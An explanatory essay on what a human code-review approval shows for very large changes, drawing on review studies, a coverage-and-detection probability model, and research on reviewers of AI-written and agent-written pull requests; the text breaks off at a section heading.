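# Human approval of changes too large to review: what a sign-off shows, and how to make it show more

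## What does a person assert by approving a change?

In code review, someone other than the author looks at a change to a program before it takes effect, and the review usually ends with a recorded approval. Approving takes one click whether the change is ten lines long or a million, and a person can do it without having read most of the change. Such an approval still permits the change, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone judged the change to be good.

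A software project keeps its shared code in a repository. A programmer who wants to change that code works on a branch, a separate line of development, and then opens a pull request. GitHub, a widely used service for storing and changing code, describes a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another (*About pull requests*). Reviewers see the proposal mainly as a diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. Merging makes the change part of the shared code. A change packet is everything the author submits for one approval: code, settings, tests, program-generated files, and the written description. An approval is a person's recorded act of letting the change proceed. The authorization is what that act permits, whether or not the approver examined it.

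### What review is for

In 1976 Michael Fagan formalized the code inspection, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. Anyone who signed off afterward had at least been present while the group went through the code. The meetings were slow and hard to schedule, and many teams moved to lighter review with software tools, where each reviewer reads alone and nobody else sees how much of the change they read.

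Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, studied what the lighter kind of code review achieved at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects. Most of those pointed to small logic errors, and five were about security. Twice as many comments (29%) proposed improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused lines. Much of the reviewing therefore served purposes other than finding defects, though comment counts cannot show how many defects the reviewers missed.

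A review can serve some of those purposes without finding a defect. One developer whom Bacchelli and Bird observed added his team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everyone would know about the change before it went in. Managers wanted to be sure nobody could change the code secretly. Programmers mentioned learning unfamiliar parts of the system and having more than one person who knew each part. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) adds organizational accountability and agreement on design.

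The mix has since changed. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large software company where AI tools are widely used. Of those asked, 71% said their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Half said that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code. They split almost evenly on whether it still helped them keep up their understanding of the codebase.

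A colleague who skims a change and approves it may have done something useful, because she now knows that the feature exists and roughly where its code is. Her approval has some value, but it doesn't show that the code is correct.

### Four things one click can mean

A person who clicks "Approve" might mean "I permit this", "I examined this", "I judge it sound" or "I answer for it". Saying "I permit this" is what grants the permission, so it is neither true nor false. "I examined this" is a claim about what the person did, and it can be false. "I judge it sound" is an opinion, which may rest on reading the code or on trust in whoever wrote it. "I answer for it" is a promise to take responsibility if the change breaks.

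People often do one of these things without the others: permit a change, examine it, judge it sound, or answer for it. A release manager may permit changes she does not intend to read, and a head of department may answer for code he has never seen. A new hire can examine every line and still have no view on whether the design is sound. An outside expert may judge a change sound but have no authority to let it in. For example, if a GitHub repository requires approvals from people with write access, an approval from someone without it does not count toward the requirement.

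The tools record approval as permission to merge. In the table of review decisions in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, "Approve" means that the changes are ready to merge, with no mention of what the reviewer looked at. Google also treats approval as permission, although its reviewers mark a change "LGTM", short for "looks good to me", which sounds like an opinion formed by looking. According to *Chapter 9 Code Review*, from the company's book on its engineering practice, the primary goal of a review is to get another engineer "to consent to the change", and the LGTM is a necessary permissions "bit", a switch that is either on or off.

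The tools also let a reviewer give full permission for a change without opening any of its files. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises going through a change one file at a time, marking each file "Viewed", and submitting the review after finishing "all the files you want". The page sets no minimum, and the "Viewed" mark is only a box that the reviewer ticks.

Reviewers themselves know that giving permission for a change is different from examining it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of respondents said that at least half the time they met a change that was too large, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One interviewee said that lots of people "just rubber stamp" pull requests. Another said that when authors are in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". These are self-reports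 from a single company, and they don't measure how much those reviewers read.

### A change of 12,000 lines

Suppose a team maintains a training pipeline, the chain of programs that collects text, cleans it and feeds it to an AI model during training. One of the team's engineers opens a pull request with a 12,000-line diff.

| Part of the change | Lines | Share of the diff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated files (written by a program from other files) | 7,000 | 58.3% |
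| Mechanical renaming (one name swapped for another throughout) | 3,000 | 25.0% |
| Tests | 1,400 | 11.7% |
| New data-filter logic (decides which documents the model learns from) | 560 | 4.7% |
| Access permissions (decide who may read or alter the data) | 40 | 0.3% |

One reviewer spends an hour on it and clicks "Approve".

The authorization covers all 12,000 lines, however the reviewer spent the hour. She may have gone straight to the 600 lines of filter logic and permissions and read them carefully. She may have started at the top of the file list, lost focus while scrolling through renamed variables, and never reached the filter. Or she may have read the description, seen that the tests passed, and spent the rest of the hour on email. In each case, the record contains only a name, a time and the word "Approved".

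### Would the reviewer have refused?

Those hours differ in how each would have gone if the change had been bad. Suppose someone had written one comparison in the filter the wrong way round, so that the pipeline keeps the documents it should drop. The reviewer who worked through the filter might well have refused the change. The one who never got there would still have approved it, so her approval is no evidence that the comparison is right. An approval is evidence of judgment only to the extent that the reviewer would have refused a bad change.

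"To the extent" matters because a change can be bad in many ways, and a reviewer may be alert to only some of them. Our reviewer might be certain to object to missing tests but quite likely to approve a permission that lets too many accounts write to the training data. Her single approval is then good evidence that the tests are there but poor evidence that the permissions are safe. It adds nothing on faults that an automatic check would have blocked anyway, such as code that does not compile.

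A reviewer who approves a change because she trusts its author is using her judgment, and would have refused the same code from a stranger, but she is judging the author rather than the change. She will therefore let through a careful engineer's rare bad change because the others were good. Relying on trust was often a sensible way to use limited attention, but it seems to be getting less so. An interviewee of Newman and colleagues used to review less rigorously when a coworker typically wrote code that worked. The interviewee said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny due to an intern's, because a reviewer often cannot tell how far the author engaged with what the AI produced.

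The test is hard to apply because no single approval can show what the reviewer would have done with a worse change. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, for instance from changes the reviewer refused in the past, or from whether the conditions of the review made a refusal possible. To refuse a bad change, the reviewer needed access to the bad line, enough time to get to it, enough competence to see what was wrong with it, a view independent of the author's, and the ability to say no.

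**Access.** Reviewers do not automatically see the whole change. GitHub's *Repository limits* caps the diff of a pull request at 20,000 loadable lines, one megabyte of raw data and 300 files, and GitHub does not show anything beyond those limits. For any single file, it loads only 400 lines automatically. Our example fits under the line limit, though a renaming that touches more than 300 files would exceed the file limit. The example would be too large for Bitbucket, a competing service, where the limit is 8,000 changed lines according to Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs*. GitHub also lets a project mark generated files so that diffs hide them by default, which would hide more than half of the example. This is often reasonable, since few people want to read machine output, but some generated files need review. The configuration of a code-testing library in a repository that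 Chromium hosts turns off the hiding for certain generated files because the comments and examples in them may be wrong and people must review them.

A pull request can also contain code written after the reviewer approved it. When the author adds code to an approved pull request, GitHub automatically withdraws the approval only if the repository requires reviews and has enabled the dismissal of stale approvals. Otherwise, the approval can remain in place.

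A reviewer who spends an hour on 12,000 lines has to average 200 lines a minute, which is too fast to read them. The diff also understates how much there is to read. One programmer told Bacchelli and Bird that reviewing even a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading much more code than the change contains. To understand the 560 lines of filter logic, for example, the reviewer has to know what the rest of the pipeline passes to them.

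**Competence.** In the same survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files take them longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. They rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. A good programmer who knows little about training data could read every line of the new filter, find the code tidy, and not notice that it throws out nearly all the text in one language.

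**Independence.** GitHub does enforce some independence. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and a person who assigns a task to Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, cannot approve the resulting pull request. These rules stop people from approving their own work, but they still allow approval by a reviewer whose whole understanding of the change comes from the system that wrote it. GitHub suggests asking Copilot what problem a pull request solves, and 79% of the people Newman and colleagues asked about using AI in review said they use it to understand changes. If the filter was based on a wrong interpretation of the requirement, a clearly written summary from the same model may repeat the mistake. Bhati raises the extreme case, asking what independent evidence is left when one model generates a change and another approves it.

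**Power to refuse.** On GitHub a reviewer can choose "Request changes" instead of approving, but this blocks the merge only if the project has configured a rule to that effect, and owners and administrators can merge a pull request that nobody has approved. This weakens review as a barrier, but approvals can still be informative, because a reviewer whose objections people ignore may still object to bad changes and approve good ones. Her approval stops being evidence about the change when she cannot withhold it. If the training run in our example started tonight and her manager had told her that the change was going in, she would approve it whether the comparison in the filter was correct or reversed, however well she understood the change.

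## How much of a change can one reviewer examine?

The reviewer of the 12,000-line change had one hour. SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, advises reviewers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, she would read about 3% of the diff in that time and would need 30 hours to read all of it. A change of a million lines, such as the rewrite of Bun (a program that runs JavaScript), would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

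Before AI systems wrote much of the code, reviewers seldom faced changes of this size. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) collected earlier measurements of change size. The median was 24 lines at Google, 32 in Linux and 263 at Lucent, a telecommunications company, so our example is 500 times the size of a typical Google change. For *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) asked 75 practitioners for the largest review they would accept, and the median answer was 800 lines. The survey recorded opinions about what is tolerable and did not measure how many of the defects in 800 lines those people would find.

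### The Cisco study

SmartBear's limits come from a study it finished in May 2006 at Cisco, which makes networking equipment. For ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's conferencing software, before it went into the shared code. They did 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, all in SmartBear's own review tool, which recorded the number of lines, the hours spent and the defects logged.

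*The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's summary of the results for AgileConnection, reports that the number of defects logged per 1,000 lines fell sharply once a review went above 200 lines. The company therefore called 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Reviewers who read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour also logged fewer defects per line. SmartBear thinks a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. It also recommends stopping after an hour. It says other research supports this, but in the article it derives the limit mainly from the other two, since reading 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour.

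Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that the developers were working on production code and not in an academic setting. That is a strength of the study, as is its size, which few studies of review match. But SmartBear was studying its own product, and its count of defects is less reliable than the limits suggest. Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* describes the method, drawing on the longer account in the company's book. SmartBear did not fully trust the defect data in its own tool, so it picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions in them. It counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, whether that was a clearer variable name or a fix for a security hole. The average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but 61% of the sampled reviews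 turned up none. All of SmartBear's conclusions about where reviewers find more defects therefore rest on about 117 reviews in which they found any.

The developers also reviewed whatever changes came up, at their own pace, and some reviewers took much longer than others over the same code. So 400 lines an hour is a rule of thumb drawn from a group and does not measure what any one person can do.

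### Why fewer logged defects need not mean more missed ones

The number of defects a reviewer logs per 1,000 lines depends on how many the code contains and what share of them she finds. SmartBear could observe only the defects logged. A large change might have a low rate because the reviewer missed many defects, or because it had fewer per line to begin with.

Large changes may well have fewer defects per line, because they often contain many lines that are hard to get wrong. The average review at Cisco covered 1,280 lines, so some must have far exceeded the 400-line maximum. In our example, 10,000 of the 12,000 lines are generated files and mechanical renaming. Suppose the 600 lines of filter logic and permissions contain 12 defects and the rest of the change has none. Those 600 lines would have 20 defects per 1,000, which SmartBear considers normal for mature code. But a reviewer who found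 all 12 would log only one defect per 1,000 lines of the whole change, which would look like a terrible review on SmartBear's chart.

Review time can produce the same pattern. According to Conley, reviewers logged defects at a fairly steady hourly rate whatever the size of the change, and 94% of reviews had fewer than 20 an hour. Suppose a reviewer logs 15 defects an hour and always stops after an hour. That is 75 defects per 1,000 lines on a 200-line change and 15 per 1,000 on a 1,000-line change. Her log would look the same whether she ran out of time with defects still in the larger change or found every defect in it.

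Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi looked at 845,316 pull requests on GitHub and found no relation between a pull request's size and the time from opening to merging. That time includes waiting as well as reading, so the result doesn't prove that reviewers skim large changes, but it also provides no evidence that they take extra care with them.

Another of SmartBear's findings is ambiguous in the same way. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the authors had written notes for the reviewers beforehand, and reviewers logged hardly any defects in that code. The authors may have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only that the code did what the author said it did. SmartBear read a sample of 300 annotated reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and following up problems elsewhere in the code, and concluded that the authors had found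 their own mistakes. Conley was not persuaded. He wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the lines that authors had annotated, which the study did not report.

### An experiment with planted defects

Measuring what reviewers miss requires knowing how many defects the code contains. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli added defects to three real changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed all three changes, and none had ever contributed to jEdit. The small change had 31 lines and three defects. The two larger ones had 233 lines with ten defects and 490 lines with nine. On average, the developers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the larger ones.

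Some defects are harder to spot than others, so the researchers also compared how often participants noticed the same kind of defect in changes of different sizes. The defect was a function call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) noticed it. Of the 25 who reviewed the 490-line change next, nine (36%) noticed a similar swap.

This is better evidence than Cisco's that reviewers miss more in larger changes, because a low score here cannot mean that there was little to find. But the small change always came first, as a warm-up, so tiredness or boredom may explain part of the drop. Participants spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large review and 21 on their second, though the drop in noticing swapped values was about the same in both. Of the 92 people who submitted the warm-up, 50 finished everything, and those who dropped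 out had done worse on the warm-up. The detection rates are therefore probably too high for programmers in general. On the other hand, they may be too low for reviewers at work, because the participants did not know the code and had no author to ask. The gap between small and large changes seems more likely than the exact percentages to hold in ordinary work.

The experiment also casts some doubt on SmartBear's speed limit. Dividing lines by average time gives a reading speed of about 520 lines an hour for the 233-line change and about 1,230 for the 490-line change. By SmartBear's rule, participants were hardly looking at the longer change, yet they found 35% of the defects in each. Much of the longer change was moved code, which probably takes less reading per line. This makes the number of lines a poor measure of how much reading a change requires, since 400 lines of new filter logic may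 need far more than an hour while 400 lines of renaming may need less.

Baum and colleagues studied whether reviewers do worse on large changes because they cannot keep enough of the code in mind. Forty-five participants took a working memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Their scores had almost no relation to how many ordinary defects they found, but were modestly related (a rank correlation of 0.24) to how many defects they found that are visible only by combining two or more separate pieces of code. Passing values to a function in the wrong order is one such defect, because the call and the function's definition each look fine alone. The number of defects participants found was more strongly related to the time they spent than to their memory scores. The researchers could not tell whether the larger changes overloaded people or people just put in less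 effort.

The reversed comparison in our training pipeline could easily be a defect of this kind. A line that drops every document scoring above 0.8 is right if a high score means spam and wrong if it means quality. The score may be defined thousands of lines away in the diff, or in a file the change does not touch.

### Files at the end of the list

The longest change in that experiment had seven files. With hundreds of files, their order also matters, because a reviewer may run out of time or attention before the end. GitHub lists files alphabetically by their location in the project, regardless of how risky they are. In slides on reviewers' behavior, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one in the list.

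A file's position affects what people find in it. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) summarizes an experiment with 106 participants from *First Come First Served* (Fregnan and colleagues, 2022). The participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than one in the last, and they spent much less time on the later files.

Rahman and colleagues then looked for signs of the same thing in real projects, using 330,343 merged pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 open-source projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7%. Because these reductions compound, a file in a 20-file pull request had about a fifth of the odds of a file in a two-file one. Reviewers can read a file carefully and have nothing to say about it, so the comments don't show how much they read. Still, we would expect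 this pattern if reviewers divide limited attention among the files.

The researchers also looked for files with hidden bugs, counting a file as having had one if the next pull request to modify it was a bug fix. They recognized bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "crash" in the descriptions of the pull request's code changes. Position made little difference to the rate of hidden bugs, which rose from 56.7% for files in first place to 61.5% for files in thirtieth.

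Less expectedly, very small pull requests were no safer than very large ones. The rate was over 60% for files in pull requests of two or three files, fell to 35.1% in those of ten, and was back above 59% in those of 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a change of two or three files can leave out the context a reviewer needs to judge it.

Another explanation is that bug fixes tend to follow one another in the same file. A programmer makes a quick two-file repair that includes a troublesome file, the repair turns out to be incomplete, and that file needs another fix. Such a file would have a record of bugs however well people reviewed it. The researchers did not control for how complex a file was or how often it changed, so their data cannot separate this explanation from weak review. Their measure of bugs is also imprecise. It covers only files that someone modified again and marks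 57% of them as buggy, which suggests that it counts a good deal of ordinary maintenance. They warn against treating ten files as an ideal size. I am wary of the dip itself, because it is very deep for a pattern that is weak overall, and a few projects with unusual habits might account for it.

The experiment and the GitHub data can both be right, because Baum and colleagues measured the share of defects that reviewers notice, while Rahman and colleagues measured how much repair work follows. A reviewer may notice most of the defects in a small change to an error-prone file and still miss more than she would in a large change to reliable code. For the same reason, comparing changes that were already small with others that were already large cannot show whether splitting a given change would help. Answering that question requires experiments that present the same change both whole and split.

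### What an hour of reading is worth

How much a reviewer's approval shows depends on how likely she was to refuse a bad change, which can be calculated from her coverage and her detection rate. Coverage is the share of the change that she examined, measured by lines or by risk. The detection rate is the chance that she notices a defect in what she examines. Multiplying the two gives the chance that she catches a defect. With 50% coverage and a 70% detection rate, she catches it 35% of the time.

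Suppose the 12,000-line change has a 20% chance of containing one serious defect before anyone reviews it. Out of 1,000 changes like it, 200 would have such a defect and 800 would be sound. The reviewer approves all the sound ones and refuses a flawed one only if she notices the defect.

If she spends her hour on 400 lines picked at random, her coverage is one thirtieth. With a detection rate of 0.7, she catches about 5 of the 200 flawed changes and approves the other 195. Of the 995 changes she approves, 19.6% are flawed, so her approval lowers the chance of a serious defect from 20% to 19.6%. Greater skill would hardly help, because a defect would almost certainly be outside the 400 lines she reads. Even if she missed nothing in them, the chance would fall only to 19.5%.

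Suppose instead that she goes straight to the 600 lines of filter logic and permissions, and that these carry 90% of the risk, meaning that a serious defect, if there is one, has a 90% chance of being in them. In the same hour and with the same skill, she reads 400 of the 600 lines, which covers two thirds of that 90%, or 60% of the risk. She now catches 84 of the 200 flawed changes, and 116 of the 916 she approves are flawed, or 12.7%, so her approval is much stronger evidence that a change is sound.

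For comparison, suppose the reviewer gets 1,000 changes small enough to read completely, with the same 20% chance of a serious defect before review. Even when she reads every line, she overlooks three defects in ten, so she catches 140 of the 200 flawed changes and approves the other 60 along with the 800 sound ones. This means 7% of her approvals are of flawed changes.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a defect before review, *c* the coverage and *d* the detection rate, the chance of a defect after approval is

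*p*(1 − *cd*) / (1 − *pcd*).

The detection rate of 0.7 is an assumption, and it is probably too high for many reviewers. Participants in the jEdit experiment found 59% of the defects in a change of only 31 lines. At that rate, the figure for the small change would be 9.3% instead of 7%. The table shows the results for a rate of 0.35, half the assumed rate.

| What the reviewer reads | Share of risk covered | Chance of a defect after approval (detection rate 0.7) | Chance of a defect after approval (detection rate 0.35) |
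| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 random lines of 12,000 | 3.3% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| 400 of the 600 risky lines | 60% | 12.7% | 16.5% |
| All 600 risky lines | 90% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Every line of a small change | 100% | 7.0% | 14.0% |

Reading all of a small change at the lower rate gives a slightly worse result than reading 400 well-chosen lines of a large one at the higher rate, so the care a reviewer takes can matter as much as the amount they read.

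The first two rows for the risky lines also show where more time is worth spending. At 400 lines an hour, finishing the 600 risky lines would take the reviewer another half hour and lower the chance of a defect from 12.7% to 8.5%. Reading the remaining 11,400 lines would take a further 28.5 hours and lower it only to 7%. A second reviewer could share those hours but would help little with defects that both reviewers tend to overlook.

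This depends on knowing where the risk is. If the 600 lines carried only half of it, reading 400 of them would leave the chance at 16.1%. If they carried only 5%, their share of the diff by length, reading them would be no better than reading lines at random. Rahman and colleagues suggest that review tools could use the size of a change or a file's past defects to put risky files first, but they did not test whether reviewers would then catch more. The reviewer also has to trust whoever ranked the files, and an author who misunderstood the change may rank a dangerous file as harmless.

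The calculation also assumes that the reviewer never refuses a sound change. Real reviewers sometimes do, and if a reviewer refused sound changes as often as flawed ones, their approvals would carry no information. Another assumption is that the defect is visible in one place. If the reviewer must see two lines in different parts of the diff to notice it, a random sample of 400 lines has only about a 1 in 900 chance of including both.

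### What a random sample can show

Random reading did badly in this calculation because there was only one defect. It does much better with faults that occur in many places. Suppose a change touches 1,500 files, and a reviewer reads 300 of them, picked at random by a program, and finds nothing wrong. Assume for now that she would have noticed any defect in a file she read.

If exactly one of the 1,500 files is defective, there is an 80% chance that she never opened it, because she left 80% of the files unread. With two defective files, the chance that she opened neither is about 80% of 80%, or 64%. Each additional defective file multiplies that chance by roughly 0.8.

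| Defective files among the 1,500 | Chance that none is among the 300 she read |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 13 | 5% |
| 75 | less than one in ten million |

So her clean sample is good evidence that fewer than about 1% of the files are defective, but poor evidence that none are. If only one file were defective, she would have to read 1,425 of the 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so sampling would save her little work.

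If she notices only 70% of the defects in the files she samples, the chance that she misses all 13 defective files rises from about 5% to about 14%. The chance of missing every defective file falls back to 5% only if there are about 20 of them. If there is just one, she misses it 86% of the time.

The sample also has to be random. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so the first 300 may be all documentation or all one component, and finding no defects in them tells a reviewer little about the other 1,200. Picking the files that look interesting may be a better way to find a defect, but the percentages in the table don't apply to a sample chosen that way.

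In the 12,000-line change, sampling suits the generated files and the renaming. A fault in the program that wrote the generated files will often appear in many of them, so a modest sample is likely to include an affected file. If the renaming script damaged one line in a hundred, 30 of its 3,000 lines would be bad, and a reviewer who read 300 of them at random would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one bad line. A reviewer needs to read all 40 lines of access permissions, because a single wrong line could let an outsider alter the training data.

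## What do reviewers do when changes outrun their capacity?

A reviewer who spends her hour on the right 400 lines can learn a lot about a large change. But other changes are usually waiting, and when AI helps her colleagues write code faster, the queue can grow faster than her time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company while this happened.

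### A company told to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limits on their use. Researchers (He et al.) obtained its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

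The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same (a difference-in-differences design). If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the researchers would attribute only the rise from 22 to 26, about 18%, to AI.

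By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the increase grew with use, to about 46% at April 2026 usage levels. The rest of the doubling was a company-wide rise that cannot be attributed to AI or any other cause with this method.

Developers chose for themselves whether and when to use AI, so the estimate is too high if they tended to start just as they began working harder for other reasons. Their output was flat in the months before they started, which makes an existing upward trend unlikely, but they may have changed other habits in the same month. The estimate could also be too low, because 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded AI use had opened pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written. The estimated average effect of adopting AI ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

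A more important limit is that the study was designed to measure output. The company-wide review figures cover one company over time, with no similar company for comparison. He and colleagues can show that review changed while pull requests multiplied, but not how it would have changed without AI.

### Where the extra pull requests went

From early 2025 to April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, in which the reviewer writes nothing, stayed near 50%.

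Because the total tripled, the shares alone don't show how the amount of human work changed. The table converts them into counts, starting from 100 pull requests. The counts are approximate because they assume that the shares and the growth have the same starting point.

| Human review received | Before | After | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
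| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

Reviews with comments grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The researchers also found that the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for reviews with comments. Most of the additional pull requests got a silent approval or no human review at all. At least half of those that no human reviewed got an AI review, since only 16% of all pull requests had no AI review.

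A silent approval can follow a careful reading, and most of these changes were short enough to read. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which takes about nine minutes to read at 400 lines an hour. The difficulty was that pull requests became more numerous as well as longer. To read everything, each reviewer would have had to get through twice as many pull requests, with the typical one 1.7 times as long, or roughly three and a half times as many lines.

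Review did not get faster either. He and colleagues measured how long pull requests took from the first piece of code to the merge. In 2025, the threshold for the slowest tenth peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. Among pull requests on which a person had commented, however, it was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The overall threshold fell because more changes were merged without a person commenting on them.

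Some of the fall in human review, from 89% to 68%, reflected company policy rather than less diligent reviewers, because late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The data also don't suggest that reviewers were more careless with AI-written code than with other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. By the end, though, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, which left few others for comparison.

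### What flat revert rates leave out

He and colleagues found no evidence that thinner review had let many more bad changes through, which should have left developers with more to undo or repair. The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change than after merging another change, but they were also about five points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. They were doing more work overall, with no sign that a larger share of it was repairs.

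This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It also fits Bacchelli and Bird's finding that only 14% of review comments at Microsoft were about defects. A company that loses comments about variable names and unused lines won't necessarily revert more changes. The AI reviewers may also have caught some defects that people used to catch.

At the usage levels of April 2026, developers were opening 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before they used AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They identified fixes partly from titles, and AI tools write titles that are easier to classify, which may explain some of the difference.

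Both quality measures have large gaps. The measure of follow-up fixes counts a repair only if the same author opens it in the same repository within 7 or 14 days, so it leaves out repairs by colleagues and repairs made a month later. It also compares AI-written changes with others from the same month, so it would not show a decline in review that affected both equally.

Reverts depend on someone noticing the fault soon enough to undo the change. With the reversed comparison, our training pipeline would keep running but train the model on the wrong documents. The team might find out only months later, when the model performed poorly, or never. Overly broad access permissions do no visible harm until somebody misuses them.

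An average can also hide rare but serious harm. Suppose less careful review doubled the rate of serious security holes from one to two in every 10,000 pull requests. Even if the company found and reverted every one, its revert rate would rise by only a hundredth of a percentage point. He and colleagues had no records of outages or security incidents, and they say their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain. A team's revert rate could also stay steady while fewer and fewer of its members understood the code, and the team would discover this only when something broke and nobody knew how to fix it.

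### Habituation or earned trust?

He and colleagues did not measure whether individual reviewers became easier to satisfy. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined this in open-source projects on GitHub, using pull requests written by AI coding agents, which are programs that can carry out a whole programming task. Over about seven months of 2025, 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests submitted 11,429 reviews. The researchers ordered the reviews by how many each reviewer had already done and divided them into ten groups.

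Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the group with the least experience to 42.4% in the group with the most. Both rates are low because many reviews contain only comments, with no approval or request for changes. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines, fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

The rise of 14.5 percentage points is the difference between the two extremes. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

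Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people stop looking closely after many approvals without trouble. But the agents may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more of their work. The approval rates don't show which explanation is right. Suppose 28 of every 100 agent-written changes are good enough to merge, and a careful reviewer approves exactly those. If the agents improve until 42 are good enough, she approves those 42, and all her approvals are still of good changes. If the agents stay the same and she becomes careless, she could also reach 42 by approving the 28 good changes and 14 of the 72 bad ones. A third of her approvals would then be of bad changes.

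Yu and colleagues looked at the comments to decide between the two. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments, with a rank correlation of −0.56. The researchers argue that a reviewer who had rationally come to trust an agent would approve more but keep inspecting just as closely.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, comments are a poor measure of inspection. If the changes got better, reviewers would approve more and comment less even if they read every line as carefully as before. Second, a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might sensibly inspect its work less, as people do with a reliable colleague, so we would expect less inspection under either explanation.

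The study's other checks rule out some alternative explanations, but not the possibility that the agents got better. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient toward everyone. Agent-written pull requests did not get smaller. But the makers of all four main agents updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of how good the agents' code was.

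They also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's growing experience from the effect of time, since the agents might have improved over the same period. Only experience predicted approval. But a reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and the median reviewer had done only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two. When the researchers analyzed each agent separately, the rise in approval was clear only for GitHub's Copilot, at 9.1 points. For Devin and Codex the rise was small enough to be chance, and for Cursor the approval rate fell slightly, though far fewer people had repeatedly reviewed the work of these three.

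Reviewers may also have become better at using the agents. They often assign the tasks whose results they review, and with practice they may learn to choose tasks that the agents do well and to describe them clearly. Approvals would then rise with experience and comments would fall, even if reviewers stayed just as attentive and the agents did not improve.

I think habituation is plausible, and it may well have happened alongside real improvement in the agents. The study does not show how much of the rise habituation explains. Researchers could test this by planting defects in agent-written changes, as Baum and colleagues did in changes to jEdit, and seeing whether people notice fewer of them after months of reviewing an agent's work.

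A reviewer who approves a change because they trust the agent is judging the agent rather than the change, even if that trust turns out to be justified. The same is true when they approve a colleague's change out of trust.

### More review of agent-written code, but by whom?

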